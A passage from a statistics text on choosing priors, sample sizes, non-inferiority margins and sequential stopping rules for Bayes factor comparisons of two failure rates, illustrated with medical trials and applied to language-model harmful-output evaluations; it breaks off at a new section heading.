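An evaluator who uses a Bayes factor still has to choose a prior, and medical trials show how much this choice can matter. Many of these trials produce the same kind of data as a safety evaluation, with one count for each of two groups. When researchers recalculated the Bayes factors of published trials under a prior that links the two rates, some changed by a factor of ten or more. The largest changes came where events were rare, as harmful outputs usually are.

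### Null results from the New England Journal of Medicine

Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, started with all 207 original articles in the journal's 2015 volume. The abstracts of 45 reported no effect on at least one primary outcome. Of these, the researchers kept the articles whose results fitted a table of counts and dropped one whose result was significant on reanalysis. This left 43 null results from 36 articles, to which they applied the independent-beta test with uniform priors.

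All 43 Bayes factors favoured no effect. They ranged from 2.42 to 560.9, and only three were weak. The p-value explained about 8% of the variation in their logarithms. In one trial, 347 of 5,033 heart patients died in one group and 351 of 5,030 in the other, which gives p = 0.90 and BF01 = 77.7. In another, one cancer screening method missed 5 of 19 cases and the other missed 4 of 14. The p-value was 1, but BF01 was only 2.7 because the trial was small.

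Hoekstra and colleagues found strong but variable support for no effect overall, and expected this finding to hold under a broad range of priors. Dablander and colleagues took the 39 results that compared two proportions and calculated each Bayes factor twice, once with the independent-beta test and once with the logit test, which puts its prior on the log odds ratio. The median BF01 was 12.30 with the independent-beta test and 4.79 with the logit test. Support still varied between results with the logit test, but its typical strength fell from strong to moderate.

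One of the 39 results concerned pregnancy loss, which occurred in 15 of 493 women in one group and 13 of 488 in the other. Dablander and colleagues report a BF01 of 12.30 from the independent-beta test and 1.17 from the logit test. These figures don't match the counts, which give about 35 and 2.8. In both pairs, the independent-beta value is more than ten times the logit value for the same data.

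In a large trial of aspirin, the two Bayesian tests favour opposite hypotheses. Of 11,034 people taking a placebo, 26 had a fatal heart attack, compared with 10 of 11,037 taking aspirin. A pooled z-test gives p = 0.008. The independent-beta test gives BF01 = 19.78, strong evidence that aspirin made no difference, while the logit test gives BF10 = 5.36, moderate evidence that it did. The fatal heart attack rates, 0.24% and 0.09%, would be plausible harmful-output rates for a language model.

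### The logit test

The logit test goes back to a 1992 paper by Robert Kass and Suresh Vaidyanathan. It describes the two rates, θ1 and θ2, through their log odds:

log[θ1/(1 − θ1)] = β − ψ/2

log[θ2/(1 − θ2)] = β + ψ/2

Here β is the average of the two log odds, and ψ is their difference, the log odds ratio. The rates are equal when ψ = 0, so H0 fixes ψ at zero and H1 gives it a prior. In the software by Gronau and colleagues, β and ψ each have a standard normal prior by default. The prior on ψ gives a 95% probability that the odds ratio lies between 0.14 and 7.1. Unlike the independent-beta test, this test has no closed form, but the software's approximation is accurate even with five observations per group.

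### Why the two tests disagree

Suppose an evaluator knew that the old model's harmful-output rate was exactly 1%. With independent uniform priors, the evaluator would learn nothing from this about the new model's rate, which under H1 would still have an expected value of 50% and a 90% chance of exceeding 10%. With the default logit prior, the new model's rate would have a median of about 6% and a 27% chance of exceeding 10%.

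Independent uniform priors put most of H1's probability on large gaps, which is why the Bayes factor favoured equal rates for 0/100 against 5/100. The logit prior puts more of its probability on small gaps between low rates. In the aspirin trial, the odds of a fatal heart attack were 2.6 times as high on placebo as on aspirin, which is well within the range that is plausible under the logit prior.

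Statistics Views' *Layman’s abstract for Statistics in Medicine article on A puzzle of proportions* gives an example in which the tests rank two datasets in opposite orders:

| Counts in the two groups | BF01, independent uniform priors | BF01, logit test |
|---|---|---|
| 500/1000 against 500/1000 | 18 | 11 |
| 10/1000 against 10/1000 | 88 | 3 |

The reversal occurs because the tests measure differences on different scales. Low rates can be estimated more precisely in percentage points, where the standard error of each rate is 0.3 points at 10/1000 and 1.6 points at 500/1000. On the log-odds scale, low rates are estimated less precisely. When failures are rare, the variance of the log odds ratio is roughly 1/y1 + 1/y2, where y1 and y2 are the numbers of failures, so ten failures per model give an imprecise estimate of the ratio no matter how many prompts were tested.

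When rates are moderate, the choice between the two tests matters much less. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 35 fertility trials with the logit test. Of these, 22 supported no effect, 8 supported an effect and 5 were inconclusive. Gao, Tian and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a function that they describe as using a Cauchy prior, but it actually applies independent beta priors to tables of counts. Only three trials changed category, and none switched from supporting one hypothesis to supporting the other.

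Gao and colleagues also report that changing the standard deviation of the prior on ψ from 0.5 to 2 left every trial in the same category. This is hard to believe, because quadrupling the standard deviation should make BF01 almost four times as large when the trial is large and the observed difference is close to zero. In one trial, the reported BF10 was 0.1306 at every setting. They probably varied the prior on β instead, so their check is little evidence of how much the results depend on the prior on ψ.

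### When neither model fails

The disagreement is greatest when neither model produces any harmful output, a common result in safety testing. For 0/100 against 0/100, BF01 is 1.40 with the logit test, 12.6 with Jeffreys priors and 50.75 with uniform priors. An evaluator who started with even odds would end with a 58%, 93% or 98% probability that the rates are equal.

The gap is wider for larger tests. The table's second column gives the failure rate at which a model would have a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure.

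| Prompts per model, no failures | Rate still compatible with the data | BF01, uniform | BF01, Jeffreys | BF01, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 50.75 | 12.6 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 501 | 39.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5,001 | 125 | 1.7 |

When neither model produces a harmful output, BF01 grows in proportion to the number of prompts under uniform priors but hardly grows under the logit test, because clean runs show that both rates are low but provide little information about their ratio. After 10,000 clean responses from each model, one could still have a failure rate of 0.02% and the other 0.002%, a tenfold difference. A developer therefore learns a great deal about whether both rates are below some limit, but very little about whether the update made a rare harm several times more common.

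A Bayes factor of 50.75 measures how strongly the data favour equal harmful-output rates over different ones, but it is also easy to misread as a measure of how safe the models are. After 100 clean responses, each model could still have a harmful-output rate of nearly 3%, which would mean almost 30,000 harmful responses a day in a product that handles a million similar prompts daily.

The default logit prior also suits such low rates poorly. Its prior on β is centred on rates of 50%, and under H1 it gives a model only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of having a rate below 1%. Gronau and colleagues consider the choice of prior for β relatively inconsequential, because the prior on ψ distinguishes the hypotheses. The choice does matter little here, since centring β on a rate of 1% instead lowers BF01 for 0/100 against 0/100 from 1.40 to about 1.1, which is still next to no evidence.

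The logit test doesn't consistently detect a difference with fewer failures, either. If the old model has no failures in 100 prompts, the logit test's BF10 passes 3 (moderate evidence) when the new model has seven failures and passes 10 (strong evidence) when it has ten. The uniform-prior test passes these thresholds at eight and nine failures.

### The estimates barely change

Dablander and colleagues point out that the two approaches give nearly the same posterior intervals, the ranges that contain the difference with a stated probability given the data. For 0/100 against 0/100, the 95% interval for the difference in rates is about ±3 percentage points under both the uniform and the logit prior. In the aspirin trial, both intervals run from a few hundredths of a percentage point to about a quarter of a point. These intervals assume H1, so they leave out the possibility that the rates are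 exactly equal.

The Bayes factor is more sensitive to the prior than the interval is, because it depends directly on the prior probability density at zero difference. The Savage–Dickey density ratio gives BF01 as the posterior density at zero difference divided by the prior density there, provided the priors under the two hypotheses match suitably. For 0/100 against 0/100, uniform priors give a prior density of 1 and a posterior density of 50.75, so BF01 is 50.75. In the logit test, the density of ψ at zero rises only from 0.40 to 0.56, so BF01 is 1.40.

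With more data, the posterior densities under different reasonable priors converge, but the prior density in the Bayes factor's denominator remains the one the evaluator chose. An evaluator who reports only the interval avoids most of the dispute about priors, but an interval doesn't measure how strongly the data support equality over a difference.

### Is the Jeffreys prior ruled out?

Dablander and colleagues warn against the Jeffreys prior, and their warning extends to every independent beta prior with *a* below 1. If a test with such a prior really failed to converge on the right hypothesis when a true rate is 0 or 1, that would be a serious defect for safety testing, where a true rate may be almost zero.

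The closed-form Bayes factor doesn't show this defect. If both true rates are zero, every test ends with no failures, and for large n the formula gives

BF01 ≈ [B(a,a)/Γ(a)] · (n/2)^a

where Γ is the gamma function. This grows without limit for any positive a. With the Jeffreys prior it grows in proportion to √n, as the table above shows, and so settles on equality, though more slowly than with the uniform prior. If one rate is zero and the other is not, the test settles on a difference. When 0/100 against 5/100 becomes 0/200 against 10/200, the Jeffreys-prior BF10 rises from 2.7 to about 66.

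The density-ratio method of calculating the Bayes factor fails if a is 1/2 or less, because the prior density of the difference is then infinite at zero and the ratio has no usable denominator. The closed form avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities of the data directly. This problem is therefore no reason to exclude the Jeffreys prior from comparisons of low failure rates, though there may be other good reasons to prefer a different prior.

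### The dispute over defaults

The uniform prior has the longest history, since Jeffreys's 1935 comparison of two proportions was the first of his Bayes factor tests (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2023, *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*). Hoekstra and colleagues chose it because it was the most common option and because tailoring a prior to each trial would have meant consulting many experts. It is also simple to calculate and hard to manipulate.

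The usual objection to independent priors, made by Howard, is that the two rates are seldom unrelated. Hoffmann and colleagues repeat his example of a virus in English and Scottish cattle. Someone with independent uniform priors who learns that 80% of English cows are infected must conclude that there is an 80% chance that the Scottish rate is lower. The conclusion is even stranger for language models. If the old model is known to fail on 1% of prompts, an evaluator with the same priors must be 99% sure that the new model is worse before testing it.

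The default logit prior only partly answers this objection. It makes the expected deterioration much smaller, but in the same situation it gives a 98% probability that the new model is worse, because its prior on β pulls both rates towards 50%. To treat "better" and "worse" as about equally likely, the evaluator would have to centre β near the old model's known rate or give it a much wider prior.

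Gronau and colleagues argue that the standard normal prior on ψ favours neither option and covers a wide range of reasonable odds ratios, but is not so diffuse that it unduly favours equality. Users who know more can enter their own expectations, for example about the ratio of the two rates. A prior concentrated on small changes is often more realistic for a routine model update, but it makes H1 harder to distinguish from H0, so convincing support for equality takes more data.

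Dablander and colleagues conclude that the logit test should become the default for comparing two proportions, and Hoffmann and colleagues follow their recommendation. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers co-wrote both papers and the 2018 study that preferred the uniform prior. An evaluator who used the standard test in 2018 and the recommended one in 2022 could therefore have drawn different conclusions from the same counts. For rates near zero, an evaluator should justify the prior as clearly as the number of prompts and fix it before seeing the results.

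### Larger collections of results

The z approximation was accurate on 704 t-tests and the same 39 comparisons of proportions, but this doesn't settle which prior is right, because Aust and colleagues gave it the same prior as the exact test each time. It therefore reproduced the disagreement between the independent-beta and logit tests. Under their formula, if two priors are on the same quantity, the resulting Bayes factors differ by a factor equal to the ratio of the prior densities at the observed difference.

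*Generalized Jeffreys's approximate objective Bayes factor* applies a related approximation to 71,126 findings on ClinicalTrials.gov, of which 30,790 were significant at the 5% level. The Bayes factor favoured no effect in 4,088 of the significant findings, by more than 3 to 1 in 487 of them. An estimated 35.5% of significant findings had a BF10 below 3. In one migraine trial, the lowest dose of a drug beat placebo with p = 0.009, but BF01 was 1.06, slightly favouring no effect.

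The paper treats the 4,088 contradictory findings as candidate false positives. Its main argument is that the share of all findings with a p-value below a given level and a BF01 above 1 is close to that level, as the share of false positives would be if every null hypothesis were true. But 43% of the findings were significant, so many of the null hypotheses were presumably false. Even if all 40,336 non-significant findings came from treatments with no effect, a 5% false-positive rate would produce only about 2,100 false positives. Unless selective reporting or faulty analysis added many more, nearly half or more of the 4,088 findings must be real effects.

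The collection is also an imperfect guide to comparisons of failure counts. It includes logistic regressions, which analyse yes/no outcomes, but excludes chi-squared tests because the registry usually omits the full dimensions of their tables.

### What trials with unknown true rates cannot show

A trial's BF01 can be 35 under one prior and 2.8 under another, but this kind of reanalysis can't establish which prior gives the right answer more often, because nobody knows the true effects of the treatments. Hoekstra and colleagues defend testing for exact equality as a convenient approximation to effects too small to study with realistic samples. The approximation makes the null hypothesis useful, but it doesn't show how often a Bayes factor wrongly supports it.

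The New England Journal of Medicine sample is also limited because it contains only results that the original articles reported as null. It can't show how often either Bayes factor would indicate a difference that doesn't exist, or how many patients each test would have needed to detect a real one.

Simulations can measure both false positives and missed effects because the researcher sets the true effect. *Generalized Jeffreys's approximate objective Bayes factor* compares its approximation with a standard Bayes factor for contingency tables, using simulated 3×3 tables with 1,500 observations. When there was no effect, the standard Bayes factor almost always gave a BF10 below 1/3, while the approximation mostly stayed below 3. The approximation detected real effects more readily.

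## Exact calculations: samples needed when the test size is fixed in advance

Evaluators usually have to choose the number of prompts before seeing any results. For any given pair of true rates, they can calculate how often each method will detect the difference. At the usual thresholds, the Bayes factor needs about twice as many prompts as a 5% significance test, mostly because its false-positive rate is lower.

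### The sample size for a significance test

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the usual formula for the number of prompts per model is

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p2 − p1)²

where p1 and p2 are the true rates and p̄ is their average. The first term sets the cutoff that equal rates would rarely exceed. The second adds enough room for 80% of results to clear the cutoff when the rates differ. Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, use a slightly simpler version without the average rate, which changes the answers by only a few prompts.

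| True rates, old model against new | Prompts per model | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% against 20% | 199 | 20 and 40 |
| 2% against 5% | 588 | 12 and 29 |
| 1% against 2% | 2,319 | 23 and 46 |

The pooled z-test needs roughly 60 to 70 failures in total to detect a doubling of the failure rate, whatever the starting rate. The number of prompts therefore grows as failures become rarer, and detecting a change from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 prompts per model. To tell 2% from 5%, Fisher's test needs about 650 prompts per model, compared with 588 for the z-test.

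### The Bayes factor at its usual thresholds

The z approximation gives a rough equivalent for the Bayes factor. With n prompts per model, the effective sample size is n/2, so under a unit-information prior BF10 exceeds a threshold K when

z² > 2·ln K + ln(n/2)

To have 80% power, the expected z must be about 0.84 above this cutoff. If the true harmful-output rates are 2% and 5%, that requires roughly 1,050 prompts per model for a BF10 of 3 and 1,300 for a BF10 of 10. Uniform priors raise these estimates to about 1,200 and 1,450.

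The Bayes factor needs more prompts because its cutoff gives a lower false-positive rate. At 1,050 prompts, a BF10 of 3 corresponds to a z of 2.9. If the two models' harmful-output rates were equal, results would reach that cutoff only 0.4% of the time. A significance test at the 0.4% level would also need 1,050 prompts, because in this approximation both methods apply a cutoff to z.

An evaluator could also choose the Bayes factor threshold to match the 5% test. With 588 prompts per model, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a BF10 of about 0.4. The evaluator would then have to declare a difference even when the data favoured equal rates by 2.5 to 1, which few people who use Bayes factors would accept.

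### Counting every possible result

Two counts have only finitely many possible values. Kelter (2026), in *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, exploits this to plan medical trials without simulation or a normal approximation. His method has four steps:

1. Calculate the Bayes factor for every possible pair of counts.
2. Mark the pairs for which it passes the threshold.
3. Add up the probabilities of the marked pairs, once assuming equal rates and once assuming different rates. The sums are the false-positive rate and the power.
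4. Increase the sample size until both are acceptable.

With five patients per group, there are 36 possible pairs of counts. Under uniform priors, BF10 exceeds 3 for 12 of them. If every pair is equally probable when the rates differ, the power is 12/36, or 33%.

The same summation can determine how the methods compare at low failure rates. The table uses 100 prompts per model, and its power column assumes true rates of 2% and 10%, a gap that a test of this size has a reasonable chance of detecting.

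| Rule for declaring a difference | Power | False-positive rate, both rates 2% | False-positive rate, both rates 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled z-test, p < 0.05 | 69% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Fisher's test, p < 0.05 | 59% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| BF10 above 1, uniform priors | 59% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| BF10 above 3, uniform priors | 36% | 0.03% | 0.4% |

Requiring BF10 above 1 is almost the same rule as Fisher's test here, and the two flag the same results whenever the better model has four failures or fewer. The pooled z-test detects more differences than either and keeps its false-positive rate below 5% at these failure rates. An evaluator who replaced the z-test with the Bayes factor at a threshold of 3 would miss almost two-thirds of such differences instead of about a third.

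However, the match with Fisher's test depends on the failure rate. If both models had a true failure rate of 50%, the rule "BF10 above 1" would have a false-positive rate of 5.6%. The false-positive rate of a fixed Bayes factor threshold therefore varies with the true failure rate, even when the number of prompts stays the same.

### Power averaged over a prior

The calculations so far assume specific true rates. A Bayesian planner can instead average the power over a range of possible rates, weighted by a design prior. The Bayes factor uses a separate analysis prior, which is often vaguer.

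Pan and Banerjee (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Approach for Sample Size Determination*, show why one prior can't always serve for both design and analysis. In their example with a normal mean, a single very vague prior leaves the probability of a successful study at 50%, however large the sample. Using separate design and analysis priors avoids this problem. If the design prior narrows to a single value and the analysis prior becomes completely vague, their formula reduces to the ordinary power curve for a significance test.

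Kelter applies the two-prior approach to a trial of riociguat, a drug for a disease that hardens the skin. The disease progressed in 11 of 59 patients on the drug and 22 of 60 on placebo, which gives p = 0.024 and a Bayes factor of 4.3 in favour of a benefit over no difference. The sample sizes below are totals for both groups.

| Threshold and design prior | Patients for 80% averaged power | Patients for 80% power at fixed rates of 40% and 60% |
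|---|---|---|
| 3, flat | 309 | 204 |
| 10, mildly informative | 136 | More than 200 |

The trial planned with a threshold of 10 is less than half the size of the one planned with a threshold of 3, but only because the design prior also changed. The average benefit is 33 percentage points under the flat prior, restricted to cases in which the drug works, and 44 points under the "mildly informative" prior. Larger effects are easier to detect, so the plan needs fewer patients. The test itself is harder to pass at the higher threshold. With fixed rates of 40% and 60%, it would require about 300 patients, as the last column shows.

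Averaged power could badly mislead a safety evaluator. If a developer used Kelter's first plan and sent about 155 prompts to each model, the test would have 80% power averaged over the flat design prior, but only about a 10% chance of detecting a rise in the harmful-output rate from 2% to 5%. The prior puts most of its weight on changes that no developer expects from a routine update, so power at a few realistic fixed rates is much more informative.

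### Averaged and worst-case false-positive rates

Kelter also averages the false-positive rate over a prior. In the riociguat plans, the average falls below 5% with as few as 10 patients. Regulators may instead want the worst case, the highest false-positive rate at any shared value of the two true rates. Kelter reports a worst case of 9% for the threshold of 3 and 2.1% for the threshold of 10.

These two figures don't match the recommended sample sizes. Exact summation gives false-positive rates of 9.0% for 14 patients and 2.1% for 20, but less than 2% for 309 and less than 1% for 136. Kelter's software probably reports the highest rate across all the sample sizes it searches. If so, the riociguat plans control false positives better than the paper suggests.

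The gap between the average and the worst case is more serious in Kelter's second example, a trial of the brain-cancer vaccine ICT-107. The Bayes factor here compares "the vaccine is better" with "the vaccine is no better", rather than with exact equality. At a threshold of 3, a plan with 16 patients meets the 5% limit on average. Kelter puts its worst case at 32.7%, but that figure matches 15 patients split eight and seven. With eight patients per group, the exact figure is about 26%, still at least five times the limit.

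The average is low because "no better" includes many cases in which the vaccine is much worse than placebo, where a false positive is very unlikely. For a language model, this would be like averaging over updates that greatly improved safety. An evaluator worried about false alarms should instead look at the false-positive rate for updates that left safety unchanged.

The worst case is high mainly because of how Bayes factors correspond to p-values, and small samples have little to do with it. Shi and Yin show that when the priors are vague, the posterior probability of "no better" is nearly equal to the one-sided p-value. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, the Bayes factor for "better" is therefore about (1 − p)/p, a relationship that Aust and colleagues trace back to Jeffreys. A Bayes factor of 3 then corresponds to p = 0.25, and a Bayes factor of 10 to p = 0.09. With a threshold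 of 19, the Bayes factor test is practically the same as a one-sided 5% test and needs the same number of prompts.

A directional Bayes factor of 3 is very weak evidence by this standard. With uniform priors, if the old model gives 0 harmful responses in 100 and the new model gives 1 in 100, the Bayes factor for "the new model is worse" over "the new model is no worse" is 3.02, so a single harmful response would count as moderate evidence of deterioration.

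Kelter's final plan for the vaccine trial uses a threshold of 30 and 72 patients, with a reported worst case of 4.1%. The paper gives some sample sizes as totals in one place and per group in another, but recalculation supports the totals. It also gives the vaccine group's assumed response rate as both 50% and 60%, but only 60% fits the results. Kelter quotes January 2026 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration describing a similar approach, which sets the Bayesian criterion so that the false-positive rate stays at a chosen level, typically 2.5% one-sided.

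### When a more specific prior saves prompts

The most specific prior possible predicts one exact difference. Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, derive a simple formula for this case. If Δ is the predicted difference, σ²/n is the variance of the estimated difference, and the prediction is correct, then 80% power takes

n = (σ²/Δ²) · [0.84 + √(0.84² + 2·ln K)]²

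The matching formula for a two-sided 5% test has 1.96 in place of the square root. The square root is 2.31 for a Bayes factor threshold of 10 and 1.70 for a threshold of 3, so the Bayes factor with a threshold of 3 needs fewer observations than the significance test.

Pawel and Held apply the formula to a trial of mirtazapine for agitation in people with dementia. The investigators expected a six-point improvement and calculated that a significance test needed 99 patients per group. Aiming for a Bayes factor of 10 would have required 124, or 195 if the planners allowed for uncertainty about the size of the improvement. Aiming for a Bayes factor of 3 would have required 82. A one-sided 5% test would have required only 78, so the reduction from 99 to 82 comes from testing for an effect in only one direction and accepting weaker evidence.

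The same pattern holds for a change in the harmful-output rate from 2% to 5%. The Bayes factor figures below are approximate.

| Rule for declaring a difference | Prompts per model for 80% power | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided test at 5% | 463 | 5% |
| BF10 above 3, predicting a rise of exactly 3 points | 485 | 4% |
| Two-sided test at 5% | 588 | 5% |
| BF10 above 3, normal prior with a standard deviation of 3 points | 715 | 2.5% |
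| BF10 above 10, predicting a rise of exactly 3 points | 740 | 1% |
| BF10 above 3, one-sided unit-information prior | 905 | 0.4% |
| BF10 above 3, two-sided unit-information prior | 1,050 | 0.4% |
| BF10 above 10, two-sided unit-information prior | 1,300 | 0.1% |

Making the prior one-sided saves about 150 prompts per model at a threshold of 3. Narrowing it to differences of a few percentage points saves over 300, but the false-positive rate rises from 0.4% to 2.5%. In every row, a significance test with the same direction and false-positive rate would need about as many prompts as the Bayes factor.

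If the evaluator predicts the wrong difference, the Bayes factor can favour "no difference" even when the two rates differ. Suppose the evaluator predicts a 3-point rise, but the harmful-output rate rises only from 2% to 3%. With 5,000 prompts per model, a one-sided 5% test would detect the change about 94% of the time. The Bayes factor would favour "no difference" by more than 3 to 1 about 93% of the time, because a 1-point rise is closer to zero than to 3 points. Pawel and Held show that, as the sample grows, the power falls towards zero whenever the true difference is less than half the predicted one. A prior that spreads its weight over many differences doesn't have this problem.

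A one-sided prior has a similar weakness. If an evaluator tests only whether refusals of harmless prompts have increased, a large decrease will look like support for no change.

Sceptical priors instead increase the number of prompts needed. *Bayesian Power Analysis for A/B Testing* simulated website experiments with a typical success rate of 2.4%, close to the rates in many safety tests. It declared a difference when a 95% posterior interval lay outside a narrow band around zero, so it measured how priors affect intervals, not how they affect Bayes factors. Flat priors gave nearly the same power as the z-test. A prior that linked the two rates and favoured changes of less than 20% gave lower power but fewer false positives.

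Prior information about the old model reduces the number of prompts further. If its rate is known to be 2% from thousands of earlier prompts, the evaluator can test only the new model. Detecting a rate of 5% then takes about 233 prompts in total, compared with 1,176 for a new test of both models. Significance tests against a known rate benefit equally. The reduction depends on the test conditions staying the same. If a stricter judge would now label 4% of either model's responses harmful, the evaluator would, more than half the time, wrongly conclude that the new model was worse.

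### Showing that the new model is no worse

Evidence for equal rates usually accumulates more slowly than evidence for a difference. Pawel and Held illustrate this with a common psychological design that compares the means of two groups. If the means differ by half a standard deviation, the study needs 153 people per group to have a 95% chance of a BF10 above 6. If there is no difference, it needs 6,691 per group to have a 95% chance of a BF01 above 6.

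A normal moment prior can narrow this gap. It gives zero density to a difference of exactly zero and is highest at two chosen values, one on either side, so H1 puts little weight on differences too small to tell apart from equality. With peaks at half a standard deviation, the study needs only 997 people per group to support equality, but it needs 302 instead of 153 to detect the difference.

A developer who only needs to show that the new model isn't meaningfully worse can use a non-inferiority test, the one-sided counterpart of an equivalence test. The null hypothesis, as described in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), is that the new model is worse than the reference model by at least a chosen margin. Rejecting it supports the claim that the new model is worse by less than that margin, if at all.

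If both models have a true rate p and the margin is m, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / m²

prompts per model. At a rate of 2% with a margin of 1 percentage point, this is 2,424. The Bayes factor can support equality with far fewer prompts, but it then gives much less protection against a wrong conclusion. Each row of the table uses enough prompts for an 80% chance of concluding "no difference" or "no worse" when both rates are 2%.

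| Rule | Prompts per model | Chance of the same conclusion if the new rate is 3% | Chance if the new rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF01 above 10, uniform priors | 127 | 72% | 43% |
| BF01 above 10, unit-information prior | about 1,030 | 43% | 1% |
| Non-inferiority test, 1-point margin | 2,424 | 5% | Almost 0% |

With uniform priors, 127 prompts per model are usually enough to produce "strong evidence" that the two rates are equal. But if the harmful-output rate had risen from 2% to 5%, the same test would still produce equally strong evidence for equality 43% of the time. Uniform priors put most of their weight on much larger differences, so a high BF01 doesn't rule out a 3-point rise.

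The non-inferiority test needs more prompts because it controls this error directly. Halving the margin quadruples the sample size. At a rate of 2%, a margin of 3 percentage points would need only 270 prompts per model. *SafeStart* used a margin of this size, but for a model with a 2% rate, that margin would allow almost any rise up to 5%. When failures are rare, the margin has to be small enough to exclude a large relative increase.

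The evaluator should also fix the margin before seeing the data. *CoVeR* (2026), which tested a method for reducing the number of checks an AI search system makes, set a margin of 2 points before its full run on 2,911 questions and reported how smaller margins would affect the result. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compared compressed coding models with more precise versions on 542 tasks, using a 3-point margin chosen after seeing the results. At two model sizes, the verdict also depended on the method of calculation, since one method gave an adjusted p-value of 0.051 and another gave 0.041. Such borderline results are weak evidence that a model is "no worse" when the margin was chosen after seeing the results.

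A common shortcut is to release the new model if a significance test finds no deterioration. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a case in which this shortcut fails. They divided an evaluation into 32 categories with 512 examples each and made the new model slightly worse than the permitted margin in one category. The new model passed the shortcut test in 99.7% of trials and an exact non-inferiority test in 2.6%. Noisier data make the shortcut test easier to pass, and so does correcting it for the number of categories.

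Zhang and colleagues also give a sample-size bound that assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1. For one category, a 1-point margin and no true change, the bound requires about 180,000 prompts to guarantee 80% power at the 5% level. This is far more than 2,424 because the bound does not account for the low variance of scores when failures are rare. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, which used a bound of this kind, the procedure kept the old model every time because there were too few examples to certify the new one.

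## Stopping early: simulations and guarantees for tests that watch the data arrive

The two-sided test of 2% against 5% needs 588 prompts per model, regardless of the results. If the new model fails on ten of its first fifty prompts and the old model on none, the remaining prompts add little information. Stopping early avoids the cost of running them, but it changes the test's error rates, and statisticians disagree about whether that matters for a Bayes factor.

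### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose two models have equal rates, and an evaluator checks the p-value after every batch and stops once it falls below 0.05. Each look adds another chance of a false positive, although the risks don't simply add up because successive looks share most of their data. With equally spaced looks and roughly normal data, the false-positive rate is 8% for two looks, 14% for five, 19% for ten and 25% for twenty. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain, because the largest absolute value the z-statistic has reached so far grows without limit, even though it exceeds 1.96 only 5% of the time at any single sample size.

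A sequential significance test allows for this by setting a stricter p-value threshold at each look. Under a rule that Stuart Pocock published in 1977, an evaluator who plans five looks stops only if the p-value is below 0.016, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. To retain 80% power, the evaluator needs a maximum sample about 23% larger than a fixed test's, but many runs stop well before the maximum.

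*Bayesian A/B Testing* (2026) follows a simulated website experiment for 16 days and warns that stopping as soon as a Bayesian measure looks good can inflate false positives, just as peeking at p-values does. With vague priors, checking once a day for 16 days and stopping when the posterior probability that the new option is better first reaches 95% would give a false positive about one time in five.

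### Wald's test when the old rate is known

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two specific hypotheses. After each observation, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. Testing stops when the ratio rises to A or falls to B, where

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

Here α is the permitted false-positive rate and β is the permitted chance of missing a real difference.

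Suppose an evaluator knows from thousands of earlier prompts that the old model's harmful-output rate is 2%, and wants to test whether the new model's rate is 2% or 5%. Each harmful response from the new model multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and each harmless response multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, A is 16 and B is 0.21.

With these thresholds, the evaluator concludes that the rate is 2% after 51 prompts without a failure, or after 80 harmless responses and one failure. The evaluator concludes that the rate is 5% if the fourth failure comes within the first 32 prompts, the fifth within 63 or the sixth within 93.

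Wald's approximation for the average number of prompts divides the expected log likelihood ratio at the end of the test by its expected change per prompt. If the true rate is 5%, the ratio ends at 16 about 80% of the time and at 0.21 about 20% of the time, so the average is

[0.8·ln 16 + 0.2·ln 0.21] / [0.05·ln 2.5 + 0.95·ln(0.95/0.98)] = 1.906/0.0163 ≈ 117

The same calculation for a true rate of 2% gives 110. A fixed test with the same error rates needs 191 prompts by the normal approximation. (The earlier figure of 233 was for a two-sided test.)

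The approximation assumes that the ratio lands exactly on a threshold, but a failure multiplies the ratio by 2.5 and often carries it well past the threshold of 16. An exact calculation, which adds up the probabilities of all possible sequences, gives somewhat larger averages, but it also increases the size of the fixed test.

| Method | Average prompts if the new rate is 5% | Average prompts if the new rate is 2% |
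|---|---|---|
| Fixed test, normal approximation | 191 | 191 |
| Wald's test, ignoring overshoot | 117 | 110 |
| Fixed test, exact | 226 | 226 |
| Wald's test, exact | 134 | 116 |

By the exact figures, Wald's test needs 41% fewer prompts on average if the new model is worse and 49% fewer if it isn't. But about 15% of runs would go past 226 prompts if the rate were 5%, and about 11% would if it were 2%. The actual false-positive rates are similar, at 3.7% for Wald's test and 4.0% for the fixed test.

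When each hypothesis specifies a single rate, the Bayes factor involves no averaging over possible rates, so it equals Wald's likelihood ratio. An evaluator who stops at a Bayes factor of 10 or 1/10 is therefore running Wald's test with different thresholds. By the same approximation, the test takes an average of 116 prompts if the rate is 5% and 155 if it is 2%, with a 9% chance of error in each case. A fixed test with those error rates would need about 254. The reduction comes from stopping early, which is possible with both Bayesian and frequentist tests.

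The test has the same weakness as any Bayes factor whose alternative hypothesis is one exact difference. If the new model's true rate is 3%, the test will end in favor of 2% about three times in four.

### Simulations of sequential Bayes factors

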